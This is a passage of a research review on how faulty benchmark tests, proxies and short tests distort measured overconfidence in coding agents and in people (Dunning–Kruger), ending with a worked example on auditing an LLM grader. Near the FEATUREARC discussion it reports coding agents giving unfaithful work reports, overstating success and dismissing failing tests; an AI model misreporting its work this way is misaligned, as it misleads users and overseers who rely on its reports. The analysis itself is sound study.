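*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives one example of a test that rejected correct work and one of tests that could accept faulty work. The first task asked for a list of installed Mac applications. Agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent passed until the researchers added the missing detail to the instructions, after which all five agents they tested passed. In the second task, the tests checked only how a new cache handled errors, so a patch could pass even if its function for saving data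 did nothing.

### The worst case for overconfidence

To see how much the faults could matter, suppose that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken, that every patch for those tasks was correct and that the tests rejected all of them. True success would then be 30 points higher than the pass rate:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
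| Pass rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Highest possible true success | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Smallest possible overconfidence | 8 points | 25 points | 4 points |

All three agents are still overconfident in this worst case, but only Gemini's overconfidence exceeds the 95% margin of error. With 100 tasks, a success rate of 57% has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% margin of about 9. Claude is overconfident by 4 points and GPT by 8, so both are within that margin. The sample could also contain more than its share of broken tasks. If 30% of the benchmark is broken, a random sample of 100 would usually contain between 22 and 38 broken tasks. At 38, the overconfidence could disappear for both GPT and Claude.

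The worst case is very unlikely, though. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too weak rather than too strict, and agents would have failed some of the others even with fair tests. Agents can also pass some broken tasks. By the July audit, the best model had passed 80.3% of the full benchmark, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

A more realistic assumption is that, with fair tests, the agents would do as well on the broken tasks as on the others. Even if the actual tests rejected every patch on the broken tasks, GPT's 35 passes would come from 70 sound tasks, for a true success rate of 50%. The rates for Gemini and Claude would be 31% and 39%. GPT, Gemini and Claude would still be overconfident by 23, 46 and 22 points respectively, well beyond the sampling error.

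The audit's 30% is an estimate, and the true figure could be higher. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. They classified 403 of these (55% of the benchmark) as having faults of the kinds that can make correct patches fail. If a correct patch had been marked wrong on all 403, the overconfidence could disappear for all three models. But 223 of the 403 needed changes only to the files that run the grading, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary, and many of those faults may never have changed a grade.

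Results on the repaired benchmark also show that the finding can quickly become outdated. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the benchmark's 642 tasks. An agent with that success rate can be overconfident by at most 0.6 points on average, and would be underconfident by about 22 points if it gave the same 77% estimate as Gemini 3 Pro's reviewer.

### Which finer findings are less secure

The study's ECE values could be far off. If the tests gave the wrong result for 30% of the patches, then by the earlier bound, Claude's true ECE after the work (reported as 0.37) could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.67, and GPT's (reported as 0.42) could be as low as 0.12.

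Kaddour and colleagues also report that 62% of the predictions for failed patches were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful patches were below 30%. They present this asymmetry as evidence of overconfidence. But tests that reject sound patches would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer that correctly approved such a patch would appear confidently wrong.

Comparisons between the prompts are weaker still. Prompting models to look for bugs first gave better calibration than the standard review for every model, and cut Claude's ECE from 0.37 to 0.24. Much of that improvement came from lower estimates, which help only if success is as rare as the tests indicate. If Claude's true success rate were 57%, the standard review would be better calibrated on average, because its estimate of 61% would be 4 points too high, while the bug-hunting estimate of 47% would be 10 points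 too low.

The same problem affects Platt scaling, a standard adjustment that reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01. It brings average confidence close to the 35% pass rate. If the true success rate were 50%, the adjusted estimates would be underconfident by about 15 points.

Small changes in the success rate also affect whether the estimates made during the work are too high or too low. At 75% of the steps, GPT's average estimate was 47%, 12 points above its pass rate. Under the more realistic assumption of a 50% true success rate, it would be 3 points too low. Claude's estimate halfway through would likewise be 2 points too low instead of 10 points too high.

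The study found that the agent's estimates before the work ranked successes above failures slightly better than the standard review did afterwards, although the agent had less information then. The AUROCs before and after the work were 0.62 and 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that none of these differences is statistically significant. With as few as 22 successes for a model, the intervals are wide even if every attempt was correctly marked as a success or failure.

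Faulty tests could also make the agents look worse at ranking patches than they are. In the worst case, 30 of GPT's 65 failed patches are correct. If the errors are also unrelated to confidence, then by the earlier equation for AUROC, measured values of 0.62 and 0.58 correspond to true values of about 0.72 and 0.65.

In a test for self-preference on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points, and GPT's patches passed more often in the main study. GPT's ratings might therefore reflect a real difference in quality rather than bias.

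### Tests that accept bad patches

The worst case covers only sound patches that the tests rejected. If the tests also accepted bad patches, true success would be lower and the overconfidence larger. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors by auditing patches that had passed their benchmark's tests.

An AI agent breaks the task description into separate requirements and looks for any that the patch may not meet. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test that the developers' solution must pass and the patch must fail. A second agent then confirms that the test checks only for what the description requires, because a test based on the developers' solution alone could reject a patch for a harmless difference in implementation.

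On SWE-bench Pro, the audit rejected 219 of 751 passing patches (29.2%), which lowered the success rate from 51.4% to 36.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, it rejected 7.6% of passing patches. The highest rejection rates, including 43.5% on DeepSWE, were on benchmarks with tests written from scratch to avoid such weaknesses.

If 29.2% of the passing patches in the calibration study were also bad, true success would be about 25% for GPT, 16% for Gemini and 19% for Claude, not counting sound patches that the tests rejected. Adding the worst-case 30 points for those rejected patches would give 55%, 46% and 49%. Claude would then be overconfident by at least 12 points instead of 4. But the 29.2% comes from patches by a newer model, GPT-5.6, and may not apply to these three.

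The audit also has limits as a source of verified labels. It examines only patches that passed, so it can lower a success rate but never raise it. Language models make all its judgements. On three of the other benchmarks, Yao and colleagues tried a reduced version that reused tests written for one patch on other patches for the same task. The full audit confirmed only 49% of the rejections, mainly because some task descriptions were ambiguous about what they required.

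Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-ABS team found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some new tests depended on particular details of the reference patch. After the team revised or removed those tests, the expanded test set still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

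### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even perfect tests would not measure everything developers want from a patch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in March 2026 based on reviews by maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them which patches came from models.

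The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

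Whether to use the unadjusted or the adjusted rate depends on what is being predicted. If an agent predicts whether a maintainer will accept its patch, its prediction should be compared with the unadjusted rate, because the maintainer's rejection makes the prediction wrong even if another maintainer might have accepted the patch. The adjusted rate is better for comparing the agent's work with human work.

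Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, and others for poor style or not following the project's standards. A patch with poor style may still work, so not every rejection shows that the tests were wrong. When METR instead counted patches that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points.

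In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks and found only one task in which the tests had rejected a valid patch. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, but the sample was small and not random. The 95% interval for a rate of 1 in 27 extends to about 19%.

Adding requirements to those the tests impose can only lower the success rate, and overconfidence grows by the same amount. If maintainers accepted half of the passing patches in the calibration study, the success rates would be about 18%, 11% and 14%, and the agents would be overconfident by about 55, 66 and 47 points. Even in the worst case for faulty tests, the agents would be overconfident by about 40, 51 and 32 points if maintainers accepted half of the correct patches.

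These figures are only illustrative, because the maintainers reviewed work by other models on easier tasks, for which the human patches changed only about 17 lines on average. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise a patch after feedback. METR suggests that better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems.

### Submitting a patch and passing one's own tests

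Outside a benchmark, a company often has no independent tests for each task and has to rely on cheaper signs of success. One is whether the agent submitted a patch at all. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and compared this sign with the test results. Since only a submitted patch can pass, the last column follows from the other two:

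| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Failed runs that submitted a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 99% |

The last column gives the proxy's false accept rate, measured against the benchmark's tests. For GPT-5, submission doesn't help predict success, because every run produced a patch. False accept rates also differ widely between models, so ranking the models by submissions gives the wrong order. Gemini submitted patches least often but passed more tests than GPT-5 or Llama. If Llama had 99% confidence in every run, it would look perfectly calibrated when judged by submissions but 81 percentage points overconfident when judged by the tests.

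Repeating the runs does not reliably expose the failures. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and none passed. The five patches for the same task were usually similar, which suggests that the model had misread the task in the same way each time. A confidence score based on agreement between attempts would therefore be high for many of these failures. (Some of the failures may also be the tests' fault, given the audit of SWE-bench Verified.)

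Sometimes a coding agent should submit nothing. When Mehta fixed the bug in advance but still gave the agents the original bug report, every model edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs. Counting every submission as a success would include these unnecessary edits.

Another cheap sign is whether the agent's own tests passed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, gave ten agents 73 programming tasks in which each agent built a feature in successive stages. The agents wrote and ran their own tests, and the researchers checked each stage with hidden ones:

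| Result of the agent's own tests | Stages that passed the hidden tests of new behaviour |
|---|---|
| Passed | 52.7% |
| Failed | 45.2% |
| All stages, including those with no clear result | 50.4% |

The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. These figures imply that those tests accepted about 77% of the stages that were correct by the hidden tests and about 70% of those that were wrong. Because these rates are so close, success measured by an agent's own tests would hardly change even if its true success rate rose a great deal. An agent that was 74% confident would look well calibrated when judged by its own tests, but would be overconfident by about 24 points when judged by the hidden ones.

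An agent that misunderstands a requirement can write the same misunderstanding into its code and its tests. Errors also carried over between stages. When an agent had failed the previous stage and its own tests then passed, only 24.5% of the new stages passed the hidden tests. When its own tests failed, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or as an older problem in 321 of 367 cases. It first ran the same test on the earlier code to check in only 23 of those 321 cases.

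The hidden tests in this study seem fairly sound. The first author examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed. In 46, the specifications stated or implied the behaviour the agent missed, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code.

Agents can also overstate what a passed test proves when they report to users. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated the task's success. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to a different place from the one the user's request was tracking, and reported "Done".

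### Which event was the agent predicting?

The published excerpts from the prompts in the calibration study ask for "P(success)" before the work and "P(correct)" after it. Neither excerpt defines success or mentions hidden tests. An agent could reasonably have interpreted the question in at least three ways:

| Event | Success rate for GPT, Gemini and Claude | Are the benchmark's tests a proxy? |
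|---|---|---|
| The patch passes the hidden tests | 35%, 22%, 27% | No, they define the event |
| The patch does what the description asks | Unknown, but at most 65%, 52% and 57% if 30 tasks are broken | Yes |
| A maintainer would accept the patch | Unknown, but perhaps 18%, 11% and 14% if maintainers accept half of the passing patches | Yes, and they leave out code quality |

If the agents were predicting whether their patches would pass the hidden tests, the audits do not weaken the finding that they were overconfident. A good forecaster would lower its estimate to allow for the chance that a test requires an unstated function name. But an agent that did not know how the benchmark graded patches had little reason to do this.

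If the agents were predicting whether the patch solved the problem, part of their measured overconfidence is a grading error. The two prompts may also have led them to predict different events. "Correct" could mean only that the code works, while "success" could include passing any later checks. The difference between estimates made before and after the work would then reflect a change in the question as well as in what the agents knew.

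Researchers could test this by asking an agent for a separate probability for each of the three events. A well-calibrated agent should give a lower probability that a maintainer will accept the patch than that the patch works. If the three success rates differed, an agent that gave the same probability for all three could be well calibrated for at most one.

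## Short tests and people's judgement of their own skill

A short test can make people look more overconfident than they are, just as faulty software tests can make coding agents look more overconfident than they are. The best-known example is the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly on a test overestimate themselves the most. Psychologists have argued since 2002 about how much of the effect comes from the test and how much from the people.

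### Four studies of Cornell students

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell University students on humour, logic and grammar. After each test, the students rated their ability relative to other students, from 0 (the very bottom) to 99 (the very top). In the logic and grammar studies, they also ranked their test score and guessed how many questions they had answered correctly.

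Logic and grammar questions have definite answers. The first logic test had 20 questions from a guide to the law school admission test, and the grammar test had 20 from a guide to a teachers' exam. The second logic test had ten puzzles in which people had to choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule.

To test humour, Kruger and Dunning had eight professional comedians rate 30 jokes from 1 to 11, then dropped one whose ratings didn't agree with the others'. A student's score was the correlation between their own ratings and those of the remaining seven comedians. This measures agreement with seven professionals, which may differ from knowing what most people find funny. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged this problem and gave it as a reason for testing logic next.

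They then sorted the students by score. The table shows the average results and self-ratings of the lowest quarter:

| Test | Students in the whole study | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile for ability | Estimated percentile for test score | Correct answers, estimated and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12th | 58th | – | – |
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 68th | 62nd | 14.2 and 9.6 of 20 |
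| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th | 61st | 12.9 and 9.2 of 20 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13th | 55th | 53rd | 5.5 and 0.3 of 10 |

The top-scoring quarter ranked themselves too low. In the grammar study, their scores put them in the 89th percentile on average, but they guessed the 70th.

### The explanation by poor insight

Kruger and Dunning argued that unskilled people have a "dual burden". Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will make mistakes and will also fail to notice them, because spotting a mistake takes the same knowledge as avoiding it.

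Two experiments supported this explanation. In the first, students who had scored in the lowest and highest quarters in the grammar study came back to grade tests taken by five other students. The grades given by the highest quarter had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the lowest quarter. Seeing the other tests led the highest quarter to rank themselves higher, but the lowest quarter did not rank themselves lower.

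A random half of the students in the card-puzzle study received about ten minutes of training after the test. In the lowest-scoring quarter, trained students lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 correct answers to 1.0, while untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. When these students marked their own ten answers as right or wrong, the trained ones judged 9.3 correctly and the untrained ones 3.5.

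Because students were assigned to the training at random, this is good evidence that knowledge helps people recognise their mistakes. It is weaker evidence that poor insight explains the difference between low and high scorers. Everyone in the highest quarter had a perfect score, so a student there who marked every answer "right" without thinking would have judged all ten correctly. A student in the lowest quarter who did the same would have judged almost none correctly.

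### How luck affects the lowest quarter

A test score depends on skill and on luck, such as which questions come up and which guesses happen to be right. Sorting people by score therefore puts some unlucky people at the bottom and some lucky ones at the top.

Suppose everyone knows their own skill exactly, and a test correlates 0.7 with skill. Measure both in standard deviations from the average. If both follow a normal distribution, the lowest quarter on the test have an average score of −1.27. Their average skill is closer to the middle:

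$$\text{average skill} = 0.7 \times (-1.27) = -0.89$$

People in the lowest quarter on the test report their skill correctly, at −0.89, but appear to overrate themselves by 0.38. Those in the highest quarter appear to underrate themselves by the same amount. This is regression to the mean. People with extreme results on one measure tend to have less extreme results on another that is imperfectly correlated with it.

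A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from skill. Here it is 0.7 squared, or 0.49, which is also the expected correlation between two equivalent tests. The lowest quarter would place themselves around the 24th percentile on average, when their scores were around the 12th. Luck alone would produce this gap of about 12 points at this reliability, well short of the 40 to 57 points in the Cornell studies.

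The error in a test score also enters the analysis twice, because researchers use the same score to sort people and to calculate how far they overestimated themselves. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping". Bad luck on the test lowers a person's score and raises their apparent overconfidence by the same amount.

A second source of regression would remain even if the test measured skill perfectly. Suppose 100 students each predict a score of 14 out of 20, and half score 12 and the other half score 16. Their predictions are right on average, so by the usual definition they are well calibrated. But sorting them by actual score makes the lower half look overconfident by 2 points and the upper half underconfident by 2. A calibration study avoids this by grouping people by predicted score.

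Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* describes a 2002 simulation in which Ackerman and colleagues generated random "knowledge" and "self-rating" scores, with a correlation of 0.19, for 500 imaginary people. The quarter with the lowest knowledge scores averaged −1.22 on knowledge and −0.21 on self-rating, so they seemed to overrate themselves, although nobody in the simulation was set up to have worse insight than anyone else.

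### The first objection and the reply

Kruger and Dunning had anticipated the objection about regression to the mean. They argued that regression alone would make the top quarter's errors as large as the bottom quarter's, but the bottom quarter's were nearly four times as large.

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, answered that people also tend to rate themselves above average. Together, the two tendencies produce unequal errors. The average self-rating in the humour study was the 66th percentile. If every student had given that rating, those in the 12th percentile would have overrated themselves by 54 points, and those in the 88th would have underrated themselves by only 22.

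In their replication, the errors were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either regression or the general tendency to rate oneself above average. They also found no evidence that differences in insight explained the pattern. To reduce the effect of luck, they used one test to calculate overestimation and another to measure skill. But two versions of their difficult test correlated only 0.17, and two versions of their easy test 0.56, so the separate measure of skill was also noisy.

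Kruger and Dunning replied the same year that unreliable tests contributed to the pattern but could not fully explain it. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which Dunning and Kruger co-authored, was a larger reply. In its first study, 124 psychology students estimated their scores just after an exam marked out of 40. The lowest-scoring quarter estimated 30.4 on average and scored 22.2.

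Scores on this exam and on a second one five weeks later had a correlation of 0.50, close to the reliability in the worked example. The researchers used this figure to correct the line relating students' estimates to their scores. The correction reduced the lowest quarter's overestimate from 8.4 points to 7.2, and the highest quarter's underestimate from 1.7 to 0.2. (The 8.4 comes from a fitted line, so it differs slightly from the 8.2-point gap between the averages.)

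The 7.2 makes luck seem less important than it was. It applies to a student whose true level is as low as the lowest quarter's average score, but most students in that quarter were probably somewhat better than their scores. The class average was 28.5, so with a reliability of 0.50 the lowest quarter's true level would average about 25.4. The gap of 8.2 points would then have three parts:

| Part of the lowest quarter's overestimate | Points out of 40 |
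|---|---|
| Bad luck on the exam | 3.2 |
| Average overestimate across all the students | 3.5 |
| Extra overestimate in the lowest quarter | 1.5 |

This division is rough. The second exam covered different material, so 0.50 may understate the first exam's reliability and overstate the role of luck. Students may also have known about some of their bad luck when they made their estimates. Still, luck and overestimation shared by the whole class could together explain most of the gap.

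The second study covered a debating tournament, where competitors received no results until after six rounds. Those in the lowest quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. Judges' scores were much more reliable (0.85), and correcting for luck lowered the overestimate of those scores only from 2.0 points to 1.9. The exact size of the overestimate is unclear, because averages elsewhere in the paper imply about 1.1, but luck can't explain much of the error when the measure is this reliable.

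### A second measure of skill

Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, made better use of a second measure of skill. They asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their grade on an exam, on a scale from 0 to 10, four weeks in advance. Students whose predictions were within 0.25 points of their actual grade could win a gift voucher. The second measure, for the 67 students in the analysis, was their average first-year grade, typically based on eight courses.

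Let *o* be a student's overestimate, *p* the exam grade and *q* the second measure. The slope is the change in overestimation for each extra point of skill. These are the methods used in the two studies:

$$\text{Krueger and Mueller: } \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(o,q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)} \qquad\qquad \text{Feld and colleagues: } \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(o,q)}{\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)}$$

Luck on the exam lowers *o* and raises *p*, but it should be unrelated to first-year grades, so it drops out of both covariances. But the variance in Krueger and Mueller's formula includes luck on the second test, which pulls the slope towards zero. If the true slope were −0.60, their method would give about −0.10 with a reliability of 0.17 and −0.34 with a reliability of 0.56. Their failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

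When Feld and colleagues used only the exam grade, overestimation fell by 0.77 points for each extra point of grade. With the second measure, it fell by 0.60. By their formula for the bias, this difference implies that luck accounted for about 42% of the variation in exam grades.

Most of the effect therefore remained. The paper's equation gives an overestimate of about 1.8 grade points for a student at the 10th percentile of skill (the paper prints 1.41, which doesn't match its figures) and −0.2 for one at the 90th. The method fails if luck in the first year affected students' later confidence. Lucky students would probably have become more confident, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate.

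Feld and colleagues also criticised the 2008 correction, arguing that dividing the slope of overestimation by reliability makes the bias worse. They are right about that procedure, but the 2008 paper describes dividing the slope of students' estimates, which does not have this problem.

Dunning accepted the new method and wrote in The Psychologist that his group now used it whenever possible. But the method corrects only for luck on the test. A slope of −0.60 means that students' predictions rose by 0.40 points for each extra point of skill. This could happen if all students were equally unsure of their level and guessed close to a common value, so the result does not show that weaker students were worse at judging their own skill.

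### Do low scorers have worse insight?

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for signs of poor insight that regression to the mean would not produce. They gave 929 people from the general population Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, and asked them to rate their own intelligence. If low scorers have less insight into their own intelligence, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the line relating ratings to scores, and the line might curve.

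The researchers found no statistically significant difference in scatter, and the trend was almost perfectly straight. They concluded that the effect may be much smaller than earlier studies reported. Low scorers can still overrate themselves more when the trend is straight, so this evidence is mainly about whether poor insight explains the overrating.

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how they had converted self-ratings to an IQ scale. According to the reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, reanalysing the data with Hiller's preferred conversion still gave no evidence of the effect.

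Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, reached a different conclusion. They repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people in each, and compared two models of how people estimate their scores instead of relying on a correction for reliability. In both models, people start with a belief about their ability and adjust it based on how well they think they answered each question. In one, everyone is equally good at telling whether their answers are right, while in the other, that ability depends on skill.

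The earlier equation for measured accuracy shows why the models are hard to tell apart, because people who mark their own answers act like graders. Suppose everyone accepts 90% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones:

| Right answers out of 20 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 11 |
| 16 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 16 |

The weaker student overestimates by 5 points and the stronger one is exactly right, although they are equally good at judging any given answer. They differ only because the weaker student has more wrong answers to accept. Poor insight would add to this error. If the weaker student accepted 60% of wrong answers, the estimate would rise to 13.8.

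The results favoured the model in which low scorers are worse at judging whether an answer is right. This is the best evidence for the original explanation, because the study was large and tested it against an alternative that also predicts the pattern.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested whether such a difference causes the overestimation. They registered their plan in advance and gave 151 students and graduates visual puzzles, each with two possible answers. They measured skill on 48 puzzles and overestimation on another 90, to avoid using the same answers for both. Participants also rated their confidence in each of the 90 answers.

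Low scorers' confidence distinguished less well between their right and wrong answers because they had less information behind those answers. In judging their confidence, they used as large a share of that information as high scorers did. They were also less confident than high scorers, as they should have been. Test performance explained nearly all of the Dunning–Kruger pattern, and differences in insight did not cause it.

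In both this study and that of Jansen and colleagues, low scorers were worse at telling which of their answers were right, but the results conflict on whether this explains the overestimation. Differences between the tasks may account for some of the conflict. Knowing a grammar rule helps a person both answer a question and check the answer, and this may be less true of visual puzzles.

Motivation may also contribute to poor performers' overestimation of themselves. *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It* (Kim, Chiu and Bregant, 2015) found a weaker effect in an experiment with visual puns when people thought the task revealed little about them. But Ehrlinger and colleagues found that poor performers still overestimated themselves when they had incentives to be accurate.

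### Which claim survives

Whether people overestimate themselves depends on the task and on what they are asked to estimate. In Kruger and Dunning's first logic study, students ranked their scores in the 61st percentile on average, but their estimate of how many questions they had answered correctly was almost exact (13.3, against an actual 12.9).

The difficulty of a task can even reverse the error in how people judge themselves. Moore and Healy's *Trouble With Overconfidence* reports that people overestimate their scores on hard tasks but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, confirmed the pattern for comparisons with others in a study of 756 people. Burson and colleagues had shown in 2006 that this pattern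 changes the Dunning–Kruger effect. After a hard task everyone ranked themselves low, so the worst performers looked accurate and the best looked badly underconfident.

The claim that unskilled people make larger errors has held up best, at least for estimates of exam performance. Feld and colleagues still found a difference after removing the effect of luck, though it was smaller. This difference is an average, and many low scorers judge themselves well. One critic of the Dunning-Kruger effect reports in Social Science Space that nearly 80% of unskilled students in the critic's own data were fairly good at estimating their ability.

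Poor insight is the least secure explanation for why low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do. They would do so even if everyone had equal insight, and in the study that measured insight separately from skill, insight made almost no difference to the pattern. Still, training helps people see their mistakes, and low scorers do seem worse at spotting mistakes in grammar and logic.

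## Checking a proxy and reporting what was found

In the Dunning–Kruger research, a second measure of skill helped show how much of the effect came from luck on the test. A researcher who uses a proxy for correctness can similarly have people carefully check a sample of the answers. A badly chosen sample can make a poor proxy look accurate.

In a fictional study, Model A answers 2,000 short history questions and states its confidence in each answer. Another language model, Grader B, marks the answers against a list of reference answers. By those marks, Model A is fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.05.

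### Define "correct" first

The researcher should write down what counts as correct before choosing a grader. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the government AI evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. It advises them to define what they want to measure, state what they are leaving out and only then decide whether to automate. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that wide use does not make a metric valid.

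For Model A, "correct" could mean that an answer agrees with published historical sources on everything the question asks. The definition also needs rules for refusals, lists of guesses and dates that differ between calendars. A researcher who writes these rules after seeing the results may favour a particular conclusion, even unintentionally. Preregistration, which means fixing the plan before collecting data, guards against this. The plan should also state which result would change the conclusion.

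### Draw the sample

The next step is to sort the answers into confidence groups, split each group by the grader's verdict and check a random sample from every part. Here, people check 100 answers from each of six parts:

| Confidence | Grader's verdict | Answers | Correct out of 100 checked | Estimated correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Correct | 160 | 90 | 144 |
| Low | Wrong | 240 | 10 | 24 |
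| Middle | Correct | 360 | 90 | 324 |
| Middle | Wrong | 240 | 10 | 24 |
| High | Correct | 850 | 80 | 680 |
| High | Wrong | 150 | 20 | 30 |

The last column scales each sample up to the part it came from. In the high-confidence group, an estimated 710 of the 1,000 answers are correct, or 71%. Without this weighting, the researcher would count 100 correct answers among the 200 checked and report 50%. That figure is too low because answers the grader marked wrong make up half of those checked but only 15% of the group.

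Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that the method works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence only sorts the answers into groups. Random sampling within each group and correct weighting make the estimate valid. Checking only the low-confidence answers, where errors seem most likely, would reveal nothing about the others. Half of Model A's answers are in the high-confidence group, so leaving that group unchecked would make the model's overall accuracy uncertain by 50 percentage points.

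### How many answers to check

For a random sample of *n* answers from a group with accuracy *p*, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Answers checked in the group | Margin if accuracy is 50% | Margin if accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 6 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 3 points |

With 100 checked answers, you can estimate a group's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, and halving that margin requires 400. Even if all 100 answers are correct, up to about 3% of the group could still be wrong.

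ECE needs extra care because it includes gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance. With 100 checked answers in each group, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average measured ECE of up to about 0.04.

The best way to divide the checks depends on the aim. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, using 200 checks to estimate its overall accuracy. The typical error was 4.6 points when they divided the checks equally among the confidence groups and 2.5 points when they divided them in proportion to group size. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal division was worse than not using groups.

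A calibration study needs the accuracy of every group, so it should check a minimum number of answers in each group and then check more from the larger parts. In Model A's high-confidence group, checking 100 answers that the grader marked correct and 100 that it marked wrong gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Checking 170 and 30 instead would reduce the margin to between 5 and 6.

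A small pilot can help decide how to divide the checks among groups. Choi and colleagues first check ten answers in each group, then give more of the remaining checks to groups that are large or have accuracy near 50%. Because the pilot results affect the later sample sizes, pooling the two stages can bias the estimate. Their method treats the correctness of the pilot answers as known and uses the second stage only to estimate accuracy on the rest.

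Estimating error rates well enough to correct an overall accuracy figure can take more checks. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 checked answers give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That example is unusually favourable because the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and marks 30% of all answers correct, which is what would happen if every answer were wrong. If the grader marked half the answers correct, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide.

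### Why checking only disputed answers misleads

Running two graders and checking only the answers on which they disagree saves effort, but it can overstate a grader's accuracy because it misses the answers both got wrong. Suppose Grader B and a second grader agree on 900 of 1,000 answers. People check the other 100 and side with Grader B on 60. If the researcher assumes that all 900 shared verdicts are right, Grader B appears to be 96% accurate. But if both graders were wrong on 80 of those 900, its accuracy is 88%.

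This procedure can only make Grader B look better. Its score starts at 90% agreement and rises with each dispute decided in its favour, but nobody looks for shared mistakes, which would lower the score. Such mistakes may be common, because language models often make the same ones.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, written for makers of medical tests, includes an appendix on the problems with discrepant resolution. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates.

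Treating the disputed answers as typical causes the opposite error. Grader B was right on only 60% of them, far below its true accuracy. The human check of ROUGE had this weakness.

Disputed answers can still help explain why graders fail. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) describes a careful use of disputed test results. The researchers retested 86 of them with a third test, which matched the new test in 55 cases and the established one in 31. They reported these numbers but did not use them to decide which test was right or to change any result. A study of a grader can also check extra disputed answers, as long as it samples undisputed ones too and weights both correctly.

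### Measure errors at each level of confidence

The sample from Model A's answers gives the following results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

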